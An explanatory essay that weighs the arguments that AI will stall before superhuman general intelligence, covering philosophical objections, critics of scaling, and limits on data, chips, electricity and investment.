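# Will AI Stall Before Superhuman General Intelligence? The Case for a Ceiling and the Claim That Human Minds Are Special

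## What is being claimed, and by whom

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work people use their minds for, such as proving theorems, writing software or diagnosing illness. The best-known systems today are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text by predicting the next word. Their abilities have grown quickly, and many of the people who build them expect them to keep improving past the human level. Sceptics expect progress to stop before then. Some point to limits in the methods, or in the supply of data, money and energy. Others hold that human intelligence has powers no machine can have, often ones that nobody can yet explain. Their critics answer that such powers are hard to reconcile with the idea that minds are part of the physical world.

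Many familiar objections describe the systems of 2022 or 2023, and those of December 2026 are far more capable. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, by the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), recounts that during 2026 AI systems found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software, and a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Proofs and code that comes with tests are verifiable tasks, meaning that someone can check the results quickly and reliably. For software work, researchers track the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes half the time. The testing organisation METR put it at nearly five hours in December 2025, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026),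 a RAND study largely drafted by language models and checked by people. At the recent pace of doubling every three to four months, it would have passed a full working day by the spring. Ben Goertzel, a veteran of the field, told George Musser, for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that OpenAI's new Astra model was faster than he was but did nothing he could not do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

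### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual tasks a human can. Superhuman general intelligence is an AI system that does nearly all of them better than the best humans. Musser points out that breadth and level of ability are separate scales, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Both definitions concern performance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which builds on an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues, does not require consciousness, so a machine that outperformed every scientist without feeling anything would still qualify.

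Others set the threshold for AGI differently. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they measure with the test batteries psychologists use on people. By that measure, the older models GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored 27 and 57 per cent. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ so much in ability, schooling and tools. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and denies that human cognition is general in any meaningful way.

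These complaints are strong objections to an announcement that AGI has arrived. OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that Astra had reached or nearly reached it; Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks it came years earlier, with the first language models; Joscha Bach, another veteran, thinks it has not come yet. Forecasts also depend on definitions. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The complaints weaken a claim about a ceiling much less, because someone who says that no machine will ever have human insight is claiming that machines will always lack a particular ability, however AGI is defined.

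Scaling means improving AI by using more computation, more data and larger models. Its appeal rests on scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to the computation, data or size that went into its training. In the simplest form the error E falls as computation C grows:

E = a × C^(−b)

where researchers fit the constants a and b to experiments. Every doubling of C multiplies the error by 2^(−b), whatever the starting point. If b were 0.05, for illustration, each doubling would cut the error by about 3.4 per cent. Such a formula has no wall in it, but each further cut of the same proportion takes a doubling of the whole budget. It also describes prediction error alone, and how far a lower error brings general intelligence is a separate matter.

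A stall is a lasting halt in the growth of AI's general ability. In a slowdown, ability keeps growing, but more slowly. A pause is a halt that people choose, by law or agreement, and can end. AI has been through "winters", periods when research flagged. Goertzel remembers one in the 1990s, when people took anyone who talked of thinking machines for "a nutcase", but it ended, so it was not a stall. Sarma and colleagues list what might bring on another winter: a technical plateau, bottlenecks in computing, tighter credit, public backlash or regulation. Only the plateau would be direct evidence of a ceiling in the methods. An investor could correctly predict a crash in AI shares without showing anything about what machines can do.

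### Four questions

People who argue over whether AI will "hit a wall" are often arguing about different things:

1. Principle: is machine intelligence at or above the human level possible at all?
2. Method: can today's methods reach it?
3. Resources: will the data, computing power, money and energy last?
4. Timing: will it come soon?

A neuroscientist might regard the brain as a physical organ and see no reason why a machine could not equal it, yet still not expect to see AGI in her lifetime. She thinks that predicting text is the wrong approach, and she doubts that investors will keep paying for data centres until somebody finds the right one. A journalist might well quote her beside someone who thinks that no mechanism could reproduce the mind, though the two disagree about whether AGI is possible at all.

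If superhuman general intelligence is impossible in principle, no method will produce it at any date. But people who doubt that it will arrive soon may still think it possible, and those who doubt current methods may still expect it soon. Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, holds that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a working model of the world, grounding in the senses and the ability to plan. Yet he said in 2024 that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", while allowing that it could take much longer.

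Disputes about method often concern a few specific weaknesses. Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Bach was criticizing AI on this point when he told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system met in training and those it meets later, and models still fail on some tasks unlike their training material. Continual learning means acquiring lasting new skills and knowledge while in use, without retraining, as an employee does on the job. Human brains handle all three. Whether more work will fix the machines' weaknesses or they are limits of the whole approach is a question about method, and answering it would not settle the question of principle.

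### Naturalism and computationalism

Naturalism is the view that minds are part of the natural world and work by the same laws as everything else. Philosophers use the word loosely, according to the entry *Naturalism* (2007) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but the great majority would reject supernatural entities. Early followers of Newton accepted mental and vital forces alongside gravity and magnetism. Twentieth-century physiologists then studied nerve cells in detail and found no physical effect that needed such a force to explain it, and by mid-century only a minority of scientists believed in one.

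Computationalism is the view that thinking is a kind of computation. According to the same encyclopedia's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, its supporters hold that the mind is literally a computing system, whether its parts are neurons or silicon. A problem is computable if a computer could solve it by following a step-by-step procedure that requires no ingenuity, like the method children learn for addition. Some problems are not computable. For example, the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no single program can correctly answer every question of the form "will this machine ever answer yes?"

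Naturalism does not entail computationalism. A storm obeys physical law, yet nobody explains it by supposing that the air is calculating. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, argues that the brain could likewise be a mechanism that does not compute, and that only evidence about brains can decide the matter. A naturalist could also hold that the brain computes things that no ordinary computer can, though Piccinini sees little reason to think that neurons have access to the exotic physics this would require. The philosopher John Searle (2002) doubted that books on the brain and books on computability describe the same thing, writing that the claim "does not smell right to me". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Theory of Mind* still ranks computationalism among the most influential and most contentious approaches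 to the mind.

A person can reject computationalism and still think that a machine could match us. Forecasters simulate the weather on computers although the weather is not a computation, and engineers might one day build a brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. The physical Church–Turing principle is the conjecture that a computer can simulate any finite physical system as closely as one likes. If it is true, brain emulation is possible, at least given unlimited computing power.

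The last five words of that conjecture matter. A stricter version says that ordinary computers can exactly compute whatever physical systems do. Piccinini shows that this version fails for any truly random process and is hard even to state for quantities that vary continuously. But approximation may be enough. Turing (1950) imagined asking a continuous calculating machine for the value of pi. A digital computer could not predict the machine's exact answer, but it could choose at random among values from 3.12 to 3.16, with suitable odds, and an examiner would find it very difficult to tell the two apart.

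A common reply is that simulated thought would not be real thought, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. That may be right about consciousness, but it matters less for AGI, which depends on what a system can do. A proof written by a simulated mathematician is as valid as the same proof written by a human.

### Unexplained and inexplicable

Nobody can yet describe in detail how a brain arrives at a new idea. The claim that no mechanism could ever arrive at one needs a separate argument, because it doesn't follow from this gap in current science.

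*Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recalls that the physicist Lord Kelvin saw deep mystery in how generations of trees come from one acorn and in how a person moves an arm. Kelvin lived before biologists had X-ray images of DNA or had found the sliding fibres that contract a muscle. His case suggests that a strong sense of mystery, even in a first-rate physicist, is weak evidence that no explanation exists, though one case does not prove that every mystery can be solved.

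Claims of impossibility can succeed, as Turing's proof about unanswerable questions shows. Our ignorance of how humans reach insights should also trouble optimists, because it means they cannot be sure that today's methods lead there. But builders do not always need the explanation first. Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", which is a fair description of the engineers who train language models now.

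### Turing's nine objections

The claim that machines can never do some particular thing was already familiar in 1950, when Turing replied to nine objections to thinking machines. He dealt briefly with two of them, that thinking belongs to the immortal soul and that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful to believe in. Three were more technical: theorems in logic, especially Gödel's, limit what any one machine can prove or answer; the nervous system is continuous while a digital computer works in discrete steps; and no set of rules could cover everything a person might do. Two others were the argument that a machine cannot feel and Ada Lovelace's remark of 1842 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, could originate nothing. The remaining two were the argument from extrasensory perception and what Turing called arguments from various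 disabilities.

These last take the form "you will never be able to make one to do X". Turing's examples of X included being kind, having a sense of humour, learning from experience, using words properly, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. He observed that people seldom offered any support for such statements, and he thought they were generalizing from the machines they knew. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, each of them ugly and useful for one narrow purpose, and concludes that all machines must be like that. He compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Many of the limits people had seen, he added, came from the machines' tiny memories.

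This explains why people believe in the limits, but it doesn't show that the limits are unreal. The same habit of mind can also lead people to mistake a few years of rapid progress for a law of nature. Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". He also forecast that by about 2000 an average questioner, after five minutes, would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling a computer from a person. The date was too early, but that doesn't affect his argument about what is possible in principle.

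Turing called telepathy "quite a strong" objection to the idea that machines can think. He believed the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming, and he saw that if it were real, the idea that our bodies move by the known laws of physics would be among the first we'd have to abandon. Later research did not support that evidence, but his reasoning was sound, because facts could overturn naturalism.

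### Who answers how

Williams separates today's sceptics by much the same test. Those he calls responsible accept what AI can already do. Most fundamentally, they do not assume that human abilities depend on mysterious mechanisms that machines could not replicate even in principle. He counts the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among them. Their disagreement with people who expect superhuman AI within a few years is about speed and scale. Williams leans towards their side, and thinks that in their best arguments they do not dispute the direction in which AI is heading.

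"Responsible" is a loaded word that covers several things. Williams also withholds it from anyone who confidently predicts that deep learning, the technique behind today's models, is about to hit a wall. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in 2022 that deep learning was already hitting one. His view may have been mistaken, but it was about the method and didn't depend on a hidden mechanism. "Mysterious" doesn't suit everyone who answers no on principle either, since some of them offer what they take to be a proof.

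The table draws mostly on the camps that Sarma and colleagues describe, which they present as ideal types; real people often hold a mixture.

| Who | Possible in principle? | Today's methods enough? | Will resources last? | Soon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Yes | Yes, with modest improvements | Yes | Yes: in January 2026 he predicted Nobel-level models in one to two years |
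| Yann LeCun | Yes | No | Not the main obstacle | Perhaps within a decade, perhaps much later |
| Gary Marcus | Yes | No | Not the main obstacle | No |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Yes | Left open | Slow adoption is the brake | Capability perhaps; economic change takes decades |
| Those who expect lasting bottlenecks | Yes | Perhaps, up to the human level | No: hardware, data or new ideas run short | Not the superhuman level |
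| Those who think human minds have special powers | No | No | Beside the point | Never |

Some well-known sceptics are hard to classify. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, calls true AI "utterly implausible", which is weaker than "impossible" and could equally reflect doubt about method or about principle. J. Mark Bishop, in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, rejects the idea that advances in AI will make the human race redundant, but agrees with the physicist Stephen Hawking that the widespread use of autonomous machines poses an existential danger.

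## The view that current methods will stop short of general intelligence

Several of the best-known critics of large language models are AI researchers who expect machines to match people eventually. They see nothing mysterious in the mind, but they think the industry is using the wrong methods. Most of them make some version of the argument that general intelligence is the ability to learn new things quickly from little experience, whereas language models have built up an enormous stock of skills by learning slowly from nearly everything people have written. In their view, more text enlarges the stock without making the models better learners, and the stock will never be large enough because the world keeps producing situations that nobody has written about. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which LeCun co-wrote, therefore proposes judging a system by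 how fast it learns new tasks.

The critics differ over what is missing. LeCun wants a world model, a component that predicts how an action will change the world, so that a system can compare actions and plan. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He thinks a system must learn from its own experience, and he regards language models as a "dead end" for superintelligence, according to a student newspaper's report on his May lecture at MIT (The Tech, 2026).

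In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, a 2026 stage interview, Marcus argued that pure language models will not reach AGI without symbolic methods, meaning explicit rules and logic like those in ordinary programs. He wants these to work alongside neural networks, the adjustable connections inside language models. François Chollet thinks that scaling alone does not give a system the flexibility to handle unfamiliar problems. He co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, whose puzzles measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand, mainly because AI systems need so much more practice than people do.

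### The scaling law, worked through

People who expect scaling to succeed point to how regular its returns have been. The simple formula given earlier becomes more realistic with a floor added, because no model can predict text perfectly. Nothing in the first chapter of a novel settles what the author will name a character in the second. If L is the prediction error, L₀ the floor and C the computation used in training, then

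L = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

More computation can shrink only the second term, the error above the floor. Multiplying C by k multiplies that term by k^(−b). If b is 0.05, again for illustration, ten times the computation multiplies the term by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11 per cent. Halving the term takes 2^20 times the computation, or roughly a million times, because (2^20)^(−0.05) is one half. A model with an error of 2.0 and a floor of 1.5 would get down to about 1.95 with ten times the computation and to about 1.75 with a million times.

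That rate of return looks poor, but *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that effective computation has been growing about tenfold a year. This measure counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips. At that rate, a millionfold increase would take six years, though limited resources, such as money and energy, could prevent it. The study estimates that better algorithms contribute a factor of about three to each year's growth, so even the people who talk about scaling are relying on steady changes in method.

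A larger difficulty is that L averages a model's error over all the text it predicts, and much of that text has little to do with intelligence. L would fall if a model got better at predicting legal boilerplate, song lyrics and the layout of web pages, even if it got no better at designing an experiment.

A small improvement in average prediction can also produce a large gain in ability. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish the task about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it will finish about 90 per cent of the time. The improvement on each step might barely change an average taken over all text, yet it turns an unreliable assistant into a useful one. Sarma and colleagues describe research that fits this pattern. Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, but the jumps disappeared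 when researchers scored the probability a model gave to the right answer instead of marking each answer right or wrong. Further training can also make a model much more useful without improving its prediction of ordinary text. Someone could therefore accept the scaling law and still believe either that current methods will reach AGI or that they won't.

### Learning from little

A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 95 million by the age of thirteen. In an interview covered by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), LeCun puts the training text of a typical large language model at about 20 trillion tokens, the roughly word-sized pieces into which models divide text. The model therefore trains on more than 200,000 times as much language as the child hears.

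Bouchard compares human learning with that of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated a large collection of human matches, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years before it reached the top league. Even assuming that a human professional has practised for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, about 23 years in total, Bouchard finds that people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. But AlphaStar was not a language model, and the figure measures the inefficiency of reinforcement learning as DeepMind practised it in 2019. Reinforcement learning is the tradition Sutton wants to build on. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) calls learning by trial and error "notoriously sample-inefficient". It proposes combining trial and error with learning from observation, which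 can supply a compact description of the world and leave far less to search through.

LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data as a large language model if visual input is counted, which complicates the claim that children learn from far less. The model's 20 to 30 trillion tokens, at three bytes each, come to about 60 to 90 terabytes. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, for a total of about 115 terabytes. He concludes that text contains only a small part of what people know, and that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

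Raw bytes are a crude measure, though, because one moment of vision looks much like the next. Children born blind miss nearly all of this data and still grow up to reason as well as anyone. But they can touch, hear and act on things, so their case weakens the argument for vision more than the argument for contact with the world.

Treating a newborn as a blank machine is also unfair. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, so perhaps some of a model's training should be compared with that history instead of with childhood. Once trained, a model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions, much as an adult would. But the human genome has room for less than a gigabyte of information, so a child cannot inherit a large store of knowledge. The child may well inherit a better way of learning, which Bouchard and LeCun say the machines lack.

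### Learning on the job

A language model stores its knowledge in its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that training sets, and developers normally freeze them before release. Dupoux and colleagues conclude that a deployed model learns "essentially nothing" and that the industry has outsourced learning to the engineers who collect data and retrain the system. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, the host took the strongest form of Sutton's case to be that if models cannot learn on the job, no amount of scaling will help and a new architecture will be needed.

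Simply continuing to train a network does not work well. The same weights store many things at once, so adjusting them to fit new material can overwrite the old, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Networks also tend to lose their ability to learn over time, as The Decoder, an AI news site, explains in its account of Sutton's views.

Sutton's remedy is a design called OaK. Amii's *The OaK Architecture*, the abstract of one of his talks, describes a system in which every component keeps learning. Each weight has its own step size, which controls how far the weight moves at each correction, and the system learns the step sizes too. In principle, it could leave settled knowledge nearly unchanged while revising the rest. Sutton insists on continual learning because of what he calls the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's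 approximations always need updating. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview for the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence and called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning.

Models already learn on the job in a looser sense. They can search the web, keep notes and consult records of earlier work, which adds this material to the context, the text a model can draw on when it answers. Genewein and colleagues consider this a very potent way to raise a model's ability, and they observe that some people count it as continual learning. A model working this way is like an employee who forgets everything overnight but keeps an excellent diary. That would be enough for many jobs, but a diary preserves facts better than skills. Genewein and colleagues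 still list continual learning beyond the length of the context among the large open problems.

Developers can also retrain a model and give the result to millions of users at once, whereas each human apprentice has to learn from the beginning. The gap is real, but people have found ways to cope with it, and the critic who has worked on it longest thinks it can be closed.

### Forming new concepts

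Genewein and colleagues discuss what they call the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that systems trained mainly on human writing may remain confined to human concepts. They imagine training a modern model on the usual amount of text, but containing only what people knew before Newton and industrialization. They think the model would be highly unlikely to derive general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Today's models inherit concepts such as force and causality from people who derived them from the physical world through millennia of observation and experiment.

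This thought experiment compares one model with a civilization. No scholar of 1600 could have reached general relativity alone either. Physicists needed three centuries, better instruments and many colleagues. A fairer test would let thousands of copies of the model build equipment, run experiments and read one another's results. Genewein and colleagues partly concede this by suggesting that the barrier might hold a single system near the human level while large groups of systems went further. They place the barrier between AGI and superintelligence, so even if it exists, it may not prevent AGI. They also note that new concepts need testing against reality, which would tie progress to the speed of experiments. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author, has a stronger argument for the barrier, that computation cannot discover new basic concepts without a being that has experiences. Better engineering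 would not answer this argument, because it concerns what is possible in principle.

Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* that models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where people have already built rigorous abstractions. For other fields, they propose writing such abstractions down, for instance as knowledge graphs (networks of stated facts), and training small specialist models on examples generated from them.

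A competing explanation is that computers can check answers in mathematics and programming, which makes reinforcement learning easy to apply. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, gives some reason to prefer this explanation. It reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, given the rules and the final score but none of the strategic concepts that human players had developed. However, board games are unusually well defined, and a new theory in biology has no comparable score.

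In November 2025 Bouchard asked why language models had not produced a single correct and novel idea in any academic field. Within a year, Genewein and colleagues cited an AI-built proof from OpenAI that solutions to one form of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down in finite time. They also cited a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed advantage of quantum computers. These results show that models can produce new knowledge, but both settle questions that people had posed, so they leave open whether a model could come up with a concept as fruitful as force.

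### Coping with the unfamiliar

The critics most directly deny that more data will help when they discuss distribution shift. Dupoux and colleagues give two reasons. First, real life has a heavy tail, meaning that each rare event is unlikely but rare events as a group are common. Suppose there are a million kinds of odd event on the road, each occurring once in ten million trips. About one trip in ten will then include something odd, yet a record of a million trips would contain no example of roughly nine-tenths of the kinds. Second, the world changes, so even a complete record would go out of date.

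LeCun's favourite example is driving. In a talk in Seoul, covered in IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere. He granted that language models are excellent at programming and mathematics, which he thinks involve more predictable sequences than the physical world does. The teenager's few hours follow some sixteen years of watching things move, which fits LeCun's view that a system should learn about the world first and about particular tasks later. Developers already build language models in a similar order, with general training first and tuning for particular uses afterwards. Dupoux and colleagues call this approach a first step in the right direction, but object that it depends heavily on human experts and may fail.

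Bouchard worries that AI systems may not keep up with opponents and colleagues who adapt. Some leading StarCraft players suspected that AlphaStar stopped climbing the rankings because the few hundred people at the top met it repeatedly and learned how to beat it, while it stayed the same. This is only a conjecture, but any frozen system does have this weakness. Bouchard thinks that most occupations involve similar continual change, and research more than most.

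Chollet's puzzles provide the clearest evidence on this gap and the clearest example of a critic changing his assessment. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a hidden rule and asks the solver to apply it to a new case. On the first version, GPT-4.5 got only about 10 per cent right despite its huge size, while people consistently scored above 95 per cent, as The Decoder reports. Chollet took this as proof that scaling up the initial training does not produce flexible intelligence. But in December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which worked through problems at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent. Chollet called this a surprising step up in the ability to adapt to new tasks and said that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating (quoted in Willison, 2024). Two weeks later, in a comment also quoted by Willison, he added that the test was very simple, and that passing it showed some fluid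 intelligence but revealed little about how close a system was to the human level. He has a point, since a test that detects whether an ability exists cannot measure how much of it there is. Still, o3 had an ability that the models it descended from lacked.

### What counts as a current method

In 2022 the standard method was to train a large network to predict text and then tune it to follow instructions. Developers have since added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, long reasoning in which a model writes out intermediate steps, and tools such as search engines and programs that run code. Genewein and colleagues agree with the critics that scaling up text prediction alone is not enough for AGI, but they think developers could get there fairly smoothly by adding further components. They also list faults that might require a more drastic change, including confident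 falsehoods and susceptibility to malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads. These faults have eased somewhat with each generation of models, but Genewein and colleagues do not know whether that will continue.

The narrow claim, that larger text predictors will not become AGI by size alone, has wide support even inside a leading laboratory. Marcus had already limited his claim in this way in an essay for Fortune (2025), where he wrote that the "pure scaling of data and compute" might be hitting a wall. He now says that companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods, for instance in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, while still insisting in public that scaling is enough. A prediction that current methods will fail is of little use unless it specifies the methods. If somebody built AGI from a language model that writes and runs programs, Marcus could correctly say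 that symbols had been essential, and his opponents could correctly say that a language model had achieved it.

The same vagueness affects the best-known survey on the subject. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scholarly society, published the views of 475 AI experts. Seventy-six per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI, so LeCun was evidently not alone in his doubts. But each respondent had to decide what counted as a current approach, and whether adding reinforcement learning or tools would still count as scaling it up. Someone who thought AGI was ten years away and needed one more good idea could have answered "very unlikely" without contradiction. The respondents also answered more than a year before the mathematical results of 2026, so the figure is best read as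 a record of opinion in early 2025.

### A stall, or a new method?

None of the five critics argues that machine intelligence must stop improving for good. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised more than a billion dollars, Sutton has Oak Lab, and Chollet's foundation offers prizes for new ideas. Marcus has a proposal that he believes companies are already following. Even Bouchard, the most pessimistic, expects the missing research to succeed eventually, but warns that it could take much longer than a hundred years and that nobody is in a position to know.

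Their view implies a stall only if existing methods will also stop yielding gains fairly soon and a replacement will be very slow to arrive. Sarma and colleagues describe a version of the argument meant to support the second assumption, in which current systems cannot make the conceptual leaps needed to invent their own successors, so progress must wait for people. But people made all the earlier breakthroughs without much help from AI. Anyone making this argument would still need to show that people will do worse now, with models that can write their code and check their proofs.

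Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* replies to LeCun and Marcus by drawing the history of AI as a family tree, with chatbots branching off in 2022 and long reasoning in 2024. It argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning too, so a "new paradigm" might be a fairly close relative of today's models. Much of the existing hardware and expertise would then carry over. The argument's weakness is that a family tree of past successes does not show when the next branch will come, so continual learning might take two years or thirty.

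Money could connect the two claims if investors lost patience before the next method was ready. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) allows that models may be getting more reliable but doubts that they are improving fast enough to justify the trillions invested. He also cites a report that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family cost $10 billion to develop, which is about the scale at which Sarma and colleagues expected the most informative evidence to appear. They suggested watching whether training runs of that size produce models that can handle truly new problems, questions of cause and effect, and long tasks with many steps. If performance stayed brittle on all three, the case against current methods would be much stronger.

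Human learning is also evidence about how long a halt would last. People learn language and driving with far less text and practice than machines need, so a more efficient way of learning exists, even if nobody yet knows how to build it. The critics usually cite this gap as a reason to expect slow progress, but if researchers found a comparably efficient method and could run it in the data centres built for today's less efficient methods, progress might be faster than anything scaling has delivered so far.

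## The view that resources and research will run into limits

Even if today's methods could produce AGI, developers might run out of something they need first. *The End of AI Exponentiation* (2026) points to limited computing power, a shortage of fresh data, energy constraints and diminishing returns as signs that scaling is already getting harder. Other sceptics expect AI to keep improving, but think that slow experiments, slow institutions and increasingly hard problems will hold back its effects.

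### Training data

Models are growing faster than the world's supply of new text worth training on. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers may run out of suitable material this decade, a point they call the "data wall". After that, a developer with more computing power would have to reuse old text or train on worse text, and would get less for the money.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the gains from better data with those from better model designs. They took a published design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. If developers could not keep improving their data, they would lose the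 larger of these two sources of progress. Patel and Han have no particular reason to expect data improvements to stop, and they suspect that quality matters less for large models, which have enough spare capacity to learn from text that is mostly rubbish.

Developers can also manufacture data. A model trained repeatedly on its own output tends to stop improving and may get worse, but developers can have a model work on a problem for a long time and then train its successor on the best answers. AlphaZero improved in a similar way. Simulations and practice with software produce more data, and the supply grows with computing power, so Genewein and colleagues think the data wall may slow progress without stopping it. However, manufactured data is most useful where a program can check it, so it will probably help more with mathematics than with management or history.

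*Won’t we run out of data before AI goes all the way?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies more generally that a shortage would delay developers only until they invented more efficient methods, since people learn from far less data than machines do. This is a good argument against a permanent limit, but it doesn't establish how long the delay would last.

### Chips and electricity

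According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power that a dollar buys has risen about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) discusses a 2025 blog post by Tim Dettmers, who thinks that physical limits will probably end this improvement. Developers would then have to buy more chips to get more computation. But thousands of chips working on one model must constantly exchange data, and they can spend more time waiting for it than calculating. Faster connections, new chip designs, or algorithms that need less computation would help.

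The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds no fundamental bottleneck in chip manufacturing or energy production before about 2030, so the computation used for leading models could keep growing at its current rate until then. Experts disagree about what happens afterwards.

Electricity may cause trouble sooner in particular places, because a finished data centre can't operate until it is connected to the grid. Suppose the electricity available to data centres only doubled over five years. Leading AI hardware has been getting about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, so at that rate the data centres could do roughly eleven times as much computation. If hardware and spending kept growing as they have over the past decade, the increase would be more than 700-fold. Growth in the leading models need not slow as much, because a company can devote more of its chips to a single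 model. The biggest models could therefore keep growing for a few years despite a marked slowdown across the industry.

The human body runs on about 100 watts, so a one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as ten million people. General intelligence is evidently possible on far less power than today's machines use. Engineers may take a long time to approach the brain's efficiency, but they do not need to match it to overcome a shortage of power stations.

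### Money

Spending on AI cannot keep growing at its recent rate. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware has risen about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. Mukunda (2026) puts capital spending by Alphabet and other technology giants at roughly $760 billion in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. Three more years of 2.5-fold growth would bring that to about $12 trillion, which no group of companies could raise unless AI were already transforming the economy.

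*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* examines when it pays to spend more on training. In its model, exponential growth in spending can be profitable as long as data does not run short and either hardware or LLMs keep getting more efficient at a similar pace. If hardware stopped improving, the current growth in training spending, about fivefold a year, would be too fast to maximize profit.

Shares in AI companies fell in the autumn of 2026. Lower share prices make it more expensive for companies to raise money, so a long slump could leave some data centres unbuilt. The fall is much weaker evidence about the technology, because a share price can drop when investors expect profits to arrive five years later than they had hoped. Henriques (2026), in *The AI payoff is real. The timeline is the problem*, accepts that AI will pay off and sees the timing as the difficulty. The AI winters of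 the 1970s to 1990s came when public funders tired of paying for systems that did not work, whereas AI companies now have paying customers. Private investors can also lose patience, but revenue from existing products would keep some research going.

A pause that governments or companies chose would be different from a limit on resources or research. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks in late November over concerns about self-improving AI. The delay was a response to risk, so it isn't evidence of a shortage.

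### Doing more with less

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' abilities in recent years. This is encouraging because most forecasts of a shortage assume that better AI will keep needing much more of everything. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has seen figures that outsiders can only estimate. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art. Outsiders had generally guessed much higher.

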